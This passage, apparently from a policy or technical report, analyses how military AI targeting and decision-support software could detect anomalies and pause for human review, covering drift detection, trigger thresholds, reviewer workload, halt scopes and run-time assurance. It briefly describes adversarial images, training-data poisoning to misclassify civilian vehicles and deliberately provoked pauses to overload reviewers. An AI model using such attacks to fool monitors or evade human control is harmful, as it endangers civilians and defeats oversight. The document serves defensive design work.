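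Their remedy checks whether the proposed label has enough evidence of its own, such as whether the image is close to training images of that type and whether its nearest neighbours share the label. This reduced the 87% to 7%, but the system also rejected 70% of the aircraft it should have recognised. If each rejection caused a pause, staff would have to review most of the valid cases.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found that unknown objects close to the known types are easier to locate in an image but also easier to mistake for them. The images were not overhead ones, but the same difficulty arises wherever an unknown object resembles a known one. In targeting, for example, a civilian truck may share a chassis with a military one. Software can also miss an unknown object altogether, leaving no label or score to monitor.

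An enemy can deliberately cause confident errors. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that adversarial images, which are designed to fool a model, can get high confidence scores. In an example from ARI, pieces of tape on a stop sign made software read it as a speed limit sign. An enemy might also corrupt the training data so that the model learns to class certain civilian vehicles as military. A detector that learned what is familiar from the same data would then fail to flag those vehicles. ARI argues that neither the operator nor the system could notice this in real time, but that goes a little too far, because an independent source might still conflict with the label.

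Another option is to run several models and pause when their answers differ. One set of principles reviewed by HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB similarly recommends monitoring defence AI in use against baseline models. Comparing models works only if they make different mistakes, and models trained on the same images may well give the same wrong label. Monte Carlo dropout, a version that needs less computing, runs a single model several times with random parts switched off and measures how much its answers vary. In the ship tests, it did no better than chance at detecting unknown types (49% to 52%). Awais and colleagues expected this because they had randomised only the small final part of each model, so the result isn't evidence against using separate models.

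Some errors would escape all of these checks. In the al-Baghdadi raid, the image of the vehicle could have been familiar, the confidence high and every model in agreement, but none of these checks measures who is inside a vehicle.

### Drift in the nominations

Some faults become apparent only across many cases. When Awais and colleagues trained a model on one of two ship collections and tested it on the other, it labelled 99.8% of the cargo ships correctly and none of the tankers or fishing boats. A single "cargo" label would look normal, but an unbroken run of them in a busy port would be suspicious.

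Targeting software could count its nominations per hour, the share that are buildings, or the number that rest on a single source, and look for changes from the levels seen in testing. A standard method from factory quality control is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is the count in batch t, μ is the normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The running total, S_t, starts at zero and grows when the count is above μ + k. It never falls below zero, so a long run of low counts cannot offset a later rise.

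Suppose two nominations in every batch of 100 normally rest on a single source. The engineers set k at 2 and the alarm to sound when the total exceeds 8. The next five batches contain 3, 6, 7, 6 and 6 such nominations.

| Batch | Count | Count − μ − k | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | +3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | +2 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | +2 | 9 (alarm) |

No single batch has a count above 8, so the alarm comes only from adding the counts up. The drawback is that by the fifth batch the software has already made 500 nominations, about two and a half hours' work at 5,000 a day, and somebody has to go back over them. Smaller changes take longer to detect. A steady count of 5 would take nine batches to raise the alarm, and a steady count of 4, double the normal level, would never raise it.

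CUSUM detects only change, so it misses mistakes that the software has made at the same rate since its first day, because they are already part of μ. An enemy offensive could also cause an alarm by raising the number of nominations, even if the software has no fault. The formula detects only increases, so engineers need a second sum to detect decreases, which might be a sign of a dead sensor. They also have to avoid recalculating μ from recent data, because μ would then move with a slow drift and could hide it.

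*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that models advising commanders may drift in ways that operators cannot detect. Counting nominations by target type would help detect drift that changes the mix, but not drift that leads the software to nominate the wrong warehouses in place of the right ones, since the number of warehouses would stay the same.

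Batches are also useful for detecting unfamiliar images. Almansour and Tonguz tried statistical tests on batches of 16, 32 and 64 aerial images, and detection generally improved with batch size. The Cramér–von Mises test had a consistently high detection rate even with 16 images, while the Hellinger distance did badly on small batches. These rates cover only batches of unfamiliar images, so they don't show how often the tests would flag a normal batch. The published timings leave out the wait for enough images to arrive. An alarm doesn't identify which image in the batch caused it, so a pause would have to cover them all.

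### Operating limits

Software can check that it is within an approved area and time period, check that its data link is working, and measure the distance to friendly forces. These checks need no statistics, and a breach is easy to explain to the person who has to resolve it. If somebody had recorded Maven's vision model as suitable only for Afghanistan, an area check would have paused it on its first image of Ukraine.

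The record should list where engineers have tested the software as well as where its training data came from. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a weapon that was trained on many landscapes but has passed tests only in temperate parts of Europe. Repeated tuning to those tests could make it perform worse elsewhere, even in landscapes it was trained on.

Limits on a map are crude, since a town inside the approved area may have changed more than the countryside outside it. False navigation signals from an enemy can also make a weapon compute a position inside the approved area when it is outside. Reports of friendly positions arrive with a delay, and a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 167 metres in ten seconds. Civilians don't appear in these reports, and neither do troops without a working transmitter.

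Software can easily detect lost communications, for example when a regular signal stops. ARI calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, because an autonomous weapon can continue its mission without a link, but points out that people then cannot recall it. Pausing has the same difficulty, because the software cannot pass the case to anyone without a link. An enemy who learns that a weapon pauses when it loses contact could also stop it with a jammer.

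### Recommendations written by language models

Language models are harder to monitor because they produce prose instead of a label and a score. The white paper by HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB outlines a chat assistant that helps an operator identify an eligible target while "implicitly" considering the rules of engagement. A separate program that applied those rules could log which one a target failed, but when a language model considers them implicitly, the only thing to inspect is the text it writes.

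Ordinary software can check much of what a language model writes. Suppose a model writes that a drone filmed a launcher at certain coordinates at 14:10 and that there were no civilians within 200 metres, and cites a report for each claim. A program can confirm that both reports exist, that the coordinates and time match, and that neither report is too old. It can pause any recommendation that makes a claim without a source. It can also log the question, the records the model received and the model's version number, and pause if the supplier has changed the version since the last tests. These checks would catch invented reports and altered numbers, which are common errors in language models' output.

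They would not catch a subtler change of meaning. The report might record that the drone's operator saw no civilians, but the camera had no view of the courtyard. A summary can easily turn "no civilians seen" into "no civilians present".

Omissions are even harder to detect. A program can list the records that a model received and didn't cite, but most will be irrelevant, and picking out the one that mattered is the analyst's job in the first place.

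Confidence is also difficult to measure. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and some suppliers let users see these numbers. They measure how likely the wording is, so a true statement can have a low probability because there are many ways to phrase it. Asking the same question several times and comparing what the answers mean is often more useful, since invented details tend to vary between answers. But a mistake in the records will usually appear in every answer. In Christo's case, a model that read the faulty translation could report "launching soon" ten times out of ten.

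Manson's suggestion that a model can check its own answer has a similar weakness, because the second attempt draws on the same training and records. Measures of unfamiliarity can work on text once a network has turned it into features, but they need calibration cases. A thousand sound identifications of launchers are much easier to collect than a thousand sound answers to whatever the staff might ask.

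Asking the model to explain its recommendation doesn't solve the problem either. The explanation is also generated text, and it may not match the computation that produced the recommendation. A reviewer may find a mistake by checking each stated reason against the records. But even if every reason is correct, something the explanation leaves out may have determined the recommendation.

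## Setting the trigger level

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the software pauses. A lower trigger catches more wrong nominations but also delays more correct ones. The best setting depends on how much worse a wrong attack would be than a delayed one, and on whether the people who review the paused cases can tell which are wrong.

### An invented day of 1,000 nominations

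Maven's error rates are not public, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose targeting software makes 1,000 nominations a day and 20 are wrong. At a low trigger level, the detector flags 80% of the wrong nominations and 5% of the sound ones. It causes 65 pauses, of which 16 are justified and 49 are false alarms, and misses four errors. At a higher trigger level, it flags 60% of the wrong nominations and 1% of the sound ones. It then causes about 22 pauses, of which 12 are justified, and misses eight errors.

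At the lower trigger, three-quarters of the pauses are false alarms, even though the detector flags only 5% of sound nominations, because sound nominations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to one. Better targeting software would raise the share of false alarms. If only five nominations in 1,000 were wrong, the same detector would cause about 54 pauses, of which only four would be justified, and staff might well conclude that it had broken.

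The hypothetical detector is also far better than the one in Rainey and colleagues' radar tests, which usually had to hold up nearly a third of the images to catch about half of the errors.

Sorting the day's nominations by score shows what is at stake in choosing between the two triggers.

| Detector score | Nominations | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the higher trigger | 22 | 12 | 55% |
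| Between the two triggers | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| Below the lower trigger | 935 | 4 | 0.4% |

Both triggers pause the attacks in the top row, and neither pauses those in the bottom row. Choosing between the triggers means deciding whether a chance to catch four more errors is worth delaying 39 more attacks that are sound.

### Reviewing everything or only the flagged cases

Suppose the unit has 25 reviewers working eight hours each, which gives it 12,000 minutes of review time a day. They could spend 12 minutes on each nomination if they reviewed all of them, or about 185 minutes on each if they reviewed only the 65 flagged cases.

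The detector flags 80% of errors, and the long reviews can catch only those. Selective review stops more errors than the 12-minute review only if 0.8 times its catch rate (the share of wrong nominations that reviewers recognise as wrong) exceeds the 12-minute review's catch rate. If the long review catches 90% of the flagged errors, the unit stops 72% of all errors. That is better than a 12-minute review that catches 60%, but worse than one that catches 75%. If the 12-minute review catches more than 80%, selective review can't match it, however long each review takes. At the higher trigger, that limit falls to 60%.

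Nobody has published catch rates for targeting staff, so the nearest evidence comes from medicine. *Computed tomographic colonography* (Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, 2019) analysed 5,191 bowel scans read by seven radiologists at two hospitals. Slower readers found slightly more polyps, with detection 1% higher for each 16% of extra reading time. The number of scans already read that day mattered more. Follow-up tests confirmed polyps in 12.3% of patients whose scan was the radiologist's first of the day, but in only 7.6% from the fifth scan onwards. At one hospital the radiologists spent just as long on the later scans, so haste does not fully explain the decline. The study was observational, and more urgent scans may have come first.

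This suggests that selective review would help more by giving reviewers fewer cases than by giving them more time for each. In the hypothetical unit, a reviewer would handle 40 nominations a day under full review and two or three under selective review.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how caseload affects people who approve the actions of AI coding agents. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. When that number was 25 and the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When the reviewer saw only 64% of all actions, the share of dangerous actions that got through fell to 42%.

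The same curve gives a less clear answer for the invented unit. If reviewers began to tire after ten cases, full review would catch 77% of errors, just under the 80% for selective review. If they began to tire after 25, full review would catch 94%. Turan acknowledges that he assumed the curve rather than measuring it. The curve also has a fresh reviewer catching every error, whether they have 12 minutes or three hours.

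Selective review may have another advantage, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In the invented example, errors would make up 25% of the nominations reviewers saw if they checked only the flagged ones, compared with 2% if they checked them all.

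On those figures, reviewers would catch 70% to 84% of all errors if they looked at every case. If they looked only at flagged cases, they would catch 84% to 93% of the errors in those cases, or 67% to 74% of all errors. The two ranges for all errors overlap, so this effect alone would not be enough to choose between the approaches.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons and found that people needed more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. It found no reliable change in how well they could tell targets from everything else. Reviewers of flagged cases would therefore probably reject more wrong nominations partly because they would reject more nominations overall, including sound ones. The effect was stronger in studies where people learned after every trial whether they were right, and targeting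 staff rarely learn this so quickly. Small studies also tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias.

The Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI is the closest thing to a field test of selective review. Software scored the risk in each mammogram and sent it to one or two radiologists, instead of the usual two. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) presents the final results. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, with no difference in the share of healthy women correctly cleared. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% across nearly 106,000 women.

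However, the software also marked suspicious areas on the images, as Lund University notes, so the extra detections may have come more from those marks than from the sorting. At least one radiologist still read each mammogram. The trial therefore supports giving doubtful cases more attention, but not leaving the rest unread.

A targeting unit could divide its time in the same way. If it spent six minutes on each of the 1,000 nominations, it would have about 92 minutes left for each flagged one. If the longer review still caught 90% of the flagged errors and the short check caught 40% of the errors the detector missed, the unit would stop 16 of the 20 errors.

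### A rule for when to pause

To work out when a pause is worthwhile, let p be the chance that a nomination is wrong and r the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong one. Let C_w be the loss from a wrong attack and C_d the loss from delaying a sound one.

Without a pause, the expected cost is p·C_w. With a pause, a sound nomination costs C_d, and a wrong one costs C_w only if the reviewer misses the error. Pausing is therefore better when

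p·C_w > (1 − p)·C_d + p·(1 − r)·C_w

Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves p·r·C_w > (1 − p)·C_d. Solving for p gives the rule, which is to pause if

p > C_d / (C_d + r·C_w)

Suppose r is 0.9. If a wrong attack is 20 times as bad as a delay, the threshold is 1/(1 + 18), or about 5%. In the invented example, that would justify pausing on nominations in the middle row of the table, where 9% are wrong, so the lower trigger is better. If a wrong attack is only a fifth as bad as a delay, the threshold is 1/(1 + 0.18), or about 85%. Even in the top row, the share of wrong nominations is well below that, so the software should not pause on this detector's scores.

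The second ratio might hold for an incoming missile, where everyone at the target can die because of a short delay, while a mistaken shot may waste only an interceptor. It would not hold if the apparent missile could be a friendly aircraft, like the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003.

The pause rule is a variant of one that C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) reviews the methods that followed, which let a model decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general form, in which a model declines when its expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed loss from declining. That fixed loss doesn't account for the reviewer, who may be tired or wrong. The pause rule does so through r, and therefore pauses less readily when review is poor.

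The rule also assumes that a nomination without a pause leads straight to an attack. If a commander's ordinary approval would catch half the errors, and a pause raises that to 90%, the pause adds only 40 percentage points. Replacing 0.9 with 0.4 raises the threshold from 5% to 11%, which would favour the higher trigger. The rule also ignores sound targets that the reviewer rejects by mistake, and including them would raise the threshold further.

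Estimating p is harder than applying the formula. Engineers would have to collect nominations with known outcomes and count how many were wrong at each level of the detector's score. They can't use the classifier's confidence score instead, because a model can be 94% confident that a fuel truck is a launcher. They don't need an exact figure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that it only matters which side of the threshold the estimate falls on, so when a model needs to be more than 80% sure, 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

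Estimating the error rate takes a lot of data because errors are so rare. If one day's results showed four errors among 43 nominations, that would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 4% and 22%, which includes both the 5% and the 11% thresholds. The unit would also learn nothing about nominations that nobody reviewed in depth unless it sent a random sample of the unflagged ones for full review.

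### Whether such harms can be priced

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the harm of killing a family and the harm of delaying an air strike. Doubling both harms leaves it unchanged, so the rule can be set without putting a price on either, though many people will object to placing the two on the same scale.

Every trigger level implies a ratio, even if nobody chooses one. In the example, a unit that prefers the higher trigger gives up the chance to catch four errors to spare 39 sound attacks a delay. With r at 0.9, that makes sense only if a wrong attack is less than 11 times as bad as a delay. A commander should use that trigger only if they would sign a document with that number in it.

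Santoro notes in his Modern War Institute article that armed forces already strike such balances through doctrine and the law of armed conflict. AI systems formalise these balances.

The ratio can also be rough. For any value between 11 and about 260, the lower trigger is better than both the higher one and a pause on every nomination. People who disagree about whether a wrong attack is 20 or 200 times as bad as a delay could still agree on where to set the trigger.

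A single ratio for all targets would be indefensible, though. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse is much less serious than one on a full school, and delaying an attack on a bridge may make almost no difference because the bridge will still be there tomorrow. The software would need separate triggers for different kinds of target and surroundings.

A more troubling objection is that mistaken attacks harm civilians on the other side, while delays harm the attacker's own forces. The attacker also decides how to weigh these harms against each other, and has an obvious incentive to give civilian harm little weight. The legal presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt applies whatever weighting the attacker chooses.

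An alternative is to set a limit on missed errors, then choose the trigger that causes the fewest false alarms within that limit. Statisticians call this a Neyman–Pearson approach. In the example, a limit of four missed errors a day would mean choosing the lower trigger. A limit is easier to discuss than a ratio because it is a number of attacks, but it still implies a ratio.

Allowing no missed dangerous actions may amount to reviewing everything, even though it sounds like the ethical choice. When Turan tested a language model's risk scores on 125 proposed actions, many of them deliberately difficult, catching every dangerous one meant also stopping nearly every safe one. Minimising the weighted total of errors led to almost the same result, because he had given the worst kind of miss 50 times the weight of a false alarm.

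### When the queue grows

The rule treats C_d and r as fixed, but both depend on how many cases are waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a study of how software should share work with human experts, makes the cost of deferring a case depend on the queue, since a new case may have to wait behind others. If a backlog doubled the cost of delay, the 5% threshold in the example would rise to 10%.

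Reviewers' accuracy also changes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models experts who improve as they settle into the work, then get worse as they tire. If r fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the threshold would rise from 5% to 9%.

When reviewers are busy, it is safer for the software to nominate fewer targets until the reviewers catch up than to raise its own trigger level. Raising the level would be easy to program and optimal under the formula, but it would remove protection on the busiest days, when staff have the least time for ordinary approvals. An air defence battery can't reduce its workload this way, because the enemy determines how many missiles arrive.

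### Several detectors at once

A system that runs separate checks for old records, unfamiliar images and conflicting sources will produce more false alarms than any one check alone. Suppose ten independent checks each have a false-alarm rate of 1%. A sound nomination passes all ten with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so 9.6% of sound nominations cause a pause. In the invented example, that means 94 false alarms a day, compared with about ten for a single check.

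Real detectors are rarely independent. Two that react to snow will often raise false alarms on the same images, which brings the total below 9.6%. If no two detectors ever raised false alarms on the same nomination, the total would be 10%. The same arithmetic applies to one detector that checks ten images for each nomination.

Engineers could reduce each detector's false-alarm rate to 0.1%, which would lower the combined rate to about 1%. Each detector would then miss more errors, and a conformal trigger set at that rate would need at least 999 calibration cases.

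They could instead require two detectors to agree before the software pauses. Only 0.4% of sound nominations would then cause a pause, or about four a day. But some errors are visible to only one detector. If a map check finds a school within range of the weapon's effects, the software should pause even if the image looks normal.

The two approaches can be combined. A breach of a fixed limit, such as the distance to a protected site, would cause a pause by itself, while statistical warnings would contribute to one estimate of p with a single trigger. Building that estimate requires many examples of wrong nominations, which a good system seldom produces.

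### A controller with a risk dial

In *Expediting the targeting process responsibly using artificial intelligence* (2022), Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College propose a way for commanders to adjust human checking without setting a threshold themselves. Their controller sets how many steps of the targeting process a person must verify for each target the software detects.

The trigger level depends on the AI's confidence in its detection and the commander's tolerance for risk. The commander sets that tolerance with a dial, and might turn it down in a city full of civilians and up when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops.

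The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, risk tolerance and confidence are each scored from 0 to 100. A risk tolerance of 33 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high". Nine if-then rules set the level of human involvement for every combination of low, moderate and high, from the maximum when confidence and risk tolerance are both low to the minimum when both are high.

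Four of the nine rules apply to the example, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The controller scores minimum involvement as 0, moderate as 0.5 and maximum as 1, and averages the scores. If the four rules call for moderate, minimum, maximum and moderate involvement, the average is 0.5. An average below 0.25 leads to minimum involvement and one above 0.75 to maximum, so this target gets moderate involvement.

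With maximum involvement, a person verifies the output of every step. With minimum involvement, the AI handles everything up to the final authorisation, which a human always gives. Moderate involvement is the same as minimum, except that a person must inspect the AI's output if its confidence in the detection is too low or the estimated risk of unintended harm is too high. Those two checks are the closest the design comes to an automatic pause.

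Lowrance and colleagues worked through the arithmetic by hand and left testing the controller to future work, so their paper provides no evidence that it would catch errors or save time.

The design's main weakness is that it relies on the classifier's confidence. The paper acknowledges that classifiers make mistakes on images unlike their training data, but it treats softmax scores as probabilities. If the commander had set a high tolerance for risk, the fuel truck with a 94% score for "launcher" would probably get minimum human involvement. Engineers could partly fix this by adding a measure of how unfamiliar an image is, since the design allows for more inputs.

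A risk tolerance of 33 on the dial is hardly clearer than a confidence threshold, which Lowrance and colleagues think commanders would find unintuitive. A display could translate each setting into expected results, such as 65 pauses and four missed errors a day, if the unit had test data to support those numbers. Fuzzy logic also leaves sharp cut-offs in place, so averages of 0.24 and 0.26 lead to different procedures.

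The paper also suggests that a later version of the controller could learn how much checking to require based on whether humans had corrected its past decisions. That would be risky if reviewers were accepting outputs without much thought, because the controller would treat the lack of corrections as evidence of accuracy and require even less checking.

### Deliberately provoked pauses

An opponent who knows that the software pauses on anomalies has a reason to cause some, perhaps to protect a target for a while or to occupy the reviewers so that they have less time for other work. This matters most where delay is dangerous. A provoked pause that delays an attack on a bridge by a few hours achieves little, but one that stops an air defence system for ten seconds could be disastrous.

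Some of these pauses would still be correct. If an opponent moves equipment next to a hospital, an attack would endanger the patients, so a person should review the case whatever the opponent intended.

Keeping the triggers secret helps, although an opponent can learn something about them by noticing which attacks never come. Limiting the harm that a large number of pauses can do is more useful. The software can group pauses that have a common cause so that one person resolves them together, and it can put urgent cases first. It can also confine each pause to the affected sensor or area. The software should alert a person to any sudden increase in pauses, since the cause might be a broken sensor, a change in the weather or an enemy.

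Fewer false alarms also leave the human reviewer more spare capacity. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer could withstand a larger flood of cases, up to a limit, when fewer routine actions were escalated.

For most targets, the software should never release nominations automatically when the review queue is full. If unresolved nominations went ahead after a fixed time, an opponent could cause wrong attacks just by keeping the reviewers busy.

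## What halting means for different systems

An automatic pause has to leave a system in a safe state, and that state differs between systems. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a ground vehicle can stop in a safe place, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying in a safe circle and a spacecraft needs a safe orbit. Software that only recommends targets can usually withhold a recommendation with little risk. A bomb can't stop in mid-air, and a ship may sink if its missile defences stop firing during an attack.

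### Four scopes of halt

A halt should cover everything that the fault may have affected and as little else as possible.

| What halts | Signal that justifies it | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| One nomination | A problem with that case, such as an expired record or a school within range of the weapon's effects | All other nominations |
| A class of nominations | A problem that the cases share, such as a faulty sensor or a drift in one type of target | Nominations that don't rely on the suspect source |
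| All nominations (a return to manual operation) | Doubt about the model or its detectors, such as an untested version or use outside the approved area | People's own targeting work, using the maps and sensor feeds |
| The whole system | Evidence that an intruder controls it, or that it is sending orders nobody approved | Separate systems and voice communications |

The scope of a halt may have to grow as people learn more. If a reviewer finds that an expired record belongs to a batch of 400 that a clerk copied into the database on the same day, the software should extend the halt to every nomination that relies on the batch. After a drift alarm, the halt instead starts with the whole class and shrinks as reviewers clear cases.

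Returning to manual operation is hard because staff can handle far fewer targets without the software. With Maven, 20 or so soldiers matched a 2,000-person cell. If they lost the software and worked at the older cell's pace per person, they would handle about a hundredth as many targets. A commander who still expected the usual number would push them to rush or to switch the software back on. The plan for manual operation therefore needs a much lower goal for the number of attacks, and staff need to practice working without the software.

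Shutting down the whole system also removes things that protect people. A unit that turned off Maven, for example, would lose its markings for friendly forces and no-strike zones. Blocking outgoing orders and leaving the map readable would usually be safer, unless an intruder could have altered the map.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) addresses much larger emergencies than a fault in targeting software, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. For accidents, it recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly. Against an AI that is actively resisting control, it recommends deliberate, authorised steps of increasing severity. With targeting software, the opponent would more likely be a human intruder, but the same reasoning applies, because an intruder can adapt to an automatic response and may want a complete shutdown. The software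 could halt all nominations automatically and leave the decision on a full shutdown to a person.

### Withholding a recommendation

Suppose a decision-support system nominates a warehouse, then finds a clinic listed at the same address. It should first disable the approval function for that target but keep the evidence visible so that someone can resolve the conflict. It should then freeze everything that depends on the nomination, including the choice of weapon, the estimate of civilian harm, the aircraft assigned to the attack and any draft order. Finally, it should alert everyone who has received the nomination.

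Some dependent items are easy to overlook. If the warehouse was at the top of the target list, the next target moves up, and the software may assign the same aircraft to it. Staff may have looked at that target only briefly while the warehouse was ahead of it. The software should keep the aircraft unassigned until a person decides how to use it.

The pause should withhold only outputs that support an attack. If the doubtful nomination is a possible rocket launcher, troops nearby still need to know about it. A doubtful entry on the no-strike list should stay in force until somebody has checked it, since removing it would make an attack easier.

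When a component pauses, other software may still be using its earlier outputs. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) addresses a similar problem in control systems by giving each component a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. An identification model, for example, might guarantee that every label came from a tested version and an image less than six hours old. When the model pauses, that guarantee lapses for the doubtful labels, and any nomination software that relies on it has to stop using those labels.

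The recall should start with the actions that could cause harm soonest. In the earlier example of drift, the alarm sounded only after the software had made 500 nominations. Suppose people had approved 60 of them, sent orders for eight of those 60 and released a weapon against one of those eight. The weapon should be dealt with first, then the seven other orders, then the 52 remaining approvals. The other 440 nominations can wait, as long as the software has frozen them.

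Data tags like Maven's could help trace these outputs, but only while the tags stay attached. They are lost when an officer reads coordinates out over the radio or pastes them into a briefing. Giving each approval an expiry time would help with these copies. If an approval lasted an hour unless the system renewed it, an order based on it would lapse even if the recall message never arrived. Anyone receiving the coordinates would also have to receive the expiry time and check it.

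### Weapons already released

Nobody can recall an unguided bomb or an artillery shell once it has been fired or dropped. Some guided weapons can receive new instructions or check their own sensors in flight. These could disarm themselves, divert to empty ground or, if they have an engine, circle while a person decides whether to continue the attack.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between a system that is within its limits now and one that can stay within them. A car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash. A weapon passes a similar point when it can no longer reach a safe place to land, which may be well before impact.

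Suppose a glide bomb is travelling at 250 metres per second and can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, or about 1 g. The nearest empty ground is 500 metres to one side of the target. The sideways distance is d = ½at², so the time needed for the turn is

t = √(2d/a) = √(1,000/10) = 10 seconds

If the detector takes two seconds to confirm an anomaly and the command takes three seconds to reach the bomb, the anomaly has to appear at least 15 seconds before impact, when the bomb is still 3.75 kilometres from the target. If a person needs another 30 seconds to resolve the case, the anomaly has to appear at least 45 seconds before impact.

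| Time left when the anomaly appears | Best response in this example |
|---|---|
| More than 45 seconds | Ask a person, and divert if no answer comes in time |
| 15 to 45 seconds | Divert without waiting for an answer |
| 5 to 15 seconds | Disarm the bomb |
| Less than 5 seconds | Record the anomaly and hold any further strikes |

Disarming a bomb is much worse than diverting it, because hundreds of kilograms of metal will still hit the target at high speed and somebody will have to deal with the unexploded bomb afterwards.

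A powered weapon that can circle gives a person much more time to decide. If it has ten minutes of fuel and needs four to reach a disposal area, the person has six minutes. That is a reason to use such weapons when the target is in doubt, although they may be easier to shoot down while they circle.

Continuing can sometimes be the least harmful choice. A diverted bomb will land somewhere, so planners have to choose a diversion site before release and check that it is empty. If the only alternative is a residential street, a small rise in the chance of error doesn't justify diverting. The trigger for a pause should usually be more sensitive before release, when pausing only causes a delay, than afterwards, when it means losing a weapon and may put other people at risk.

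### Lost communications

The designers of a weapon with a data link have to decide what it does when it receives no signal. They could program it to continue unless it receives a recall, or to divert unless it regularly receives permission to continue. Under US policy, an autonomous weapon that cannot complete an engagement within set limits should end it or seek an operator's input, but a weapon without a link can only end the engagement.

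Suppose 100 weapons lose contact after launch, and new information then shows that two of their targets are wrong. If all the weapons continue, they hit both wrong targets. If they all divert, they spare those two but abandon 98 sound attacks. Diverting is better only if a wrong attack is more than 49 times as bad as abandoning a sound one. That may well be true of an attack on a crowded building, but is less likely for a bridge that a drone inspected an hour earlier.

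It makes sense to choose a weapon's response to lost contact separately for each target. A weapon aimed at a bridge might continue, while one aimed at a vehicle might continue only if it last received permission within the previous few seconds. The person who approves the attack should know which rule applies, because if the weapon is set to continue, they can't cancel the attack after contact is lost.

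The choice is easier for a decision-support system. If it cannot reach the person who has to resolve a case, it should keep withholding the recommendation.

The software also has to check that its anomaly detector is working, because a crashed detector raises no alarms and so looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitoring for missing "heartbeats", regular signals that a component is still running. A missing heartbeat should itself cause a pause.

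### Missile defence

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) begins with a fictional attack on a US destroyer in the South China Sea. The ship's Aegis air defence system could have fired automatically, but the crew had set it to wait for permission, which Montgomery calls standard practice in peacetime. Supersonic missiles sink the ship after less than five seconds' warning. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, uses the story to argue that the armed forces should build more trust in such machines. The timing is still a real difficulty, because the ship is effectively undefended if its system has to wait for a person during those five seconds.

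Aegis follows if-then rules that its crews write before a deployment. The rules sort radar contacts by features such as speed, course, altitude and whether they send a friendly identification signal. People who had operated the system told Montgomery that they did not trust it enough to let it fire under supervision alone, because they didn't fully understand how the rules interacted and knew that the weather or a nearby coastline could produce false radar contacts. A keyed switch on the ship can disable the missile launchers.

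Most of the useful checks can happen before any missile appears. Crews should update the rules when they enter a new region, and the software could alert them if they haven't. It could also warn them if the receiver for identification signals has failed. The crew would then have time to repair the fault or change the settings.

During an attack, the halt has to be much narrower. A missile at Mach 3 travels about a kilometre a second, so if the radar first detects it 25 kilometres away, the crew has about 25 seconds to respond. If the anomaly affects a single contact, the software can hold fire on it, show the crew a countdown and continue to defend against the others. The commander has to decide beforehand what happens if the countdown reaches zero, because neither firing nor holding fire is always safe.

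The system could switch to a simpler set of rules instead of ceasing fire if the anomaly affects all of it. It might fire only at contacts flying straight towards the ship at more than twice the speed of sound. This would spare airliners, but it would also let slower missiles through, and the crew would have to deal with those manually. Turning the system off makes sense only if it is endangering friendly aircraft and the ship has another defence.

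Americans for Responsible Innovation justifies exemptions from its five-second rule partly by noting that the target is a projectile already in flight. The same distinction makes sense for pauses, because a system that can hit only incoming rockets needs fewer of them than Patriot, which can also shoot down crewed aircraft.

### A complex controller with a simple backup

Switching to simpler rules when a complex system misbehaves is a standard idea in control engineering, known as run-time assurance. One common form, the Simplex architecture, has a high-performance main controller that may be too complicated to verify, an independent monitor, a simple backup, and a switch that hands control to the backup when the monitor detects danger. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller alongside a simpler one based on the older 747. The simpler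 one keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

This design spares engineers from having to prove that the main controller is always safe. They concentrate on the monitor, the switch and the backup, and they needn't repeat that work whenever the main controller changes. This would suit targeting software whose suppliers often update the models. The main controller would be the model that nominates targets, the monitor would be the set of detectors, and the switch would be a lock on approvals and outgoing orders. In a decision-support system, the backup could be as simple as holding the case.

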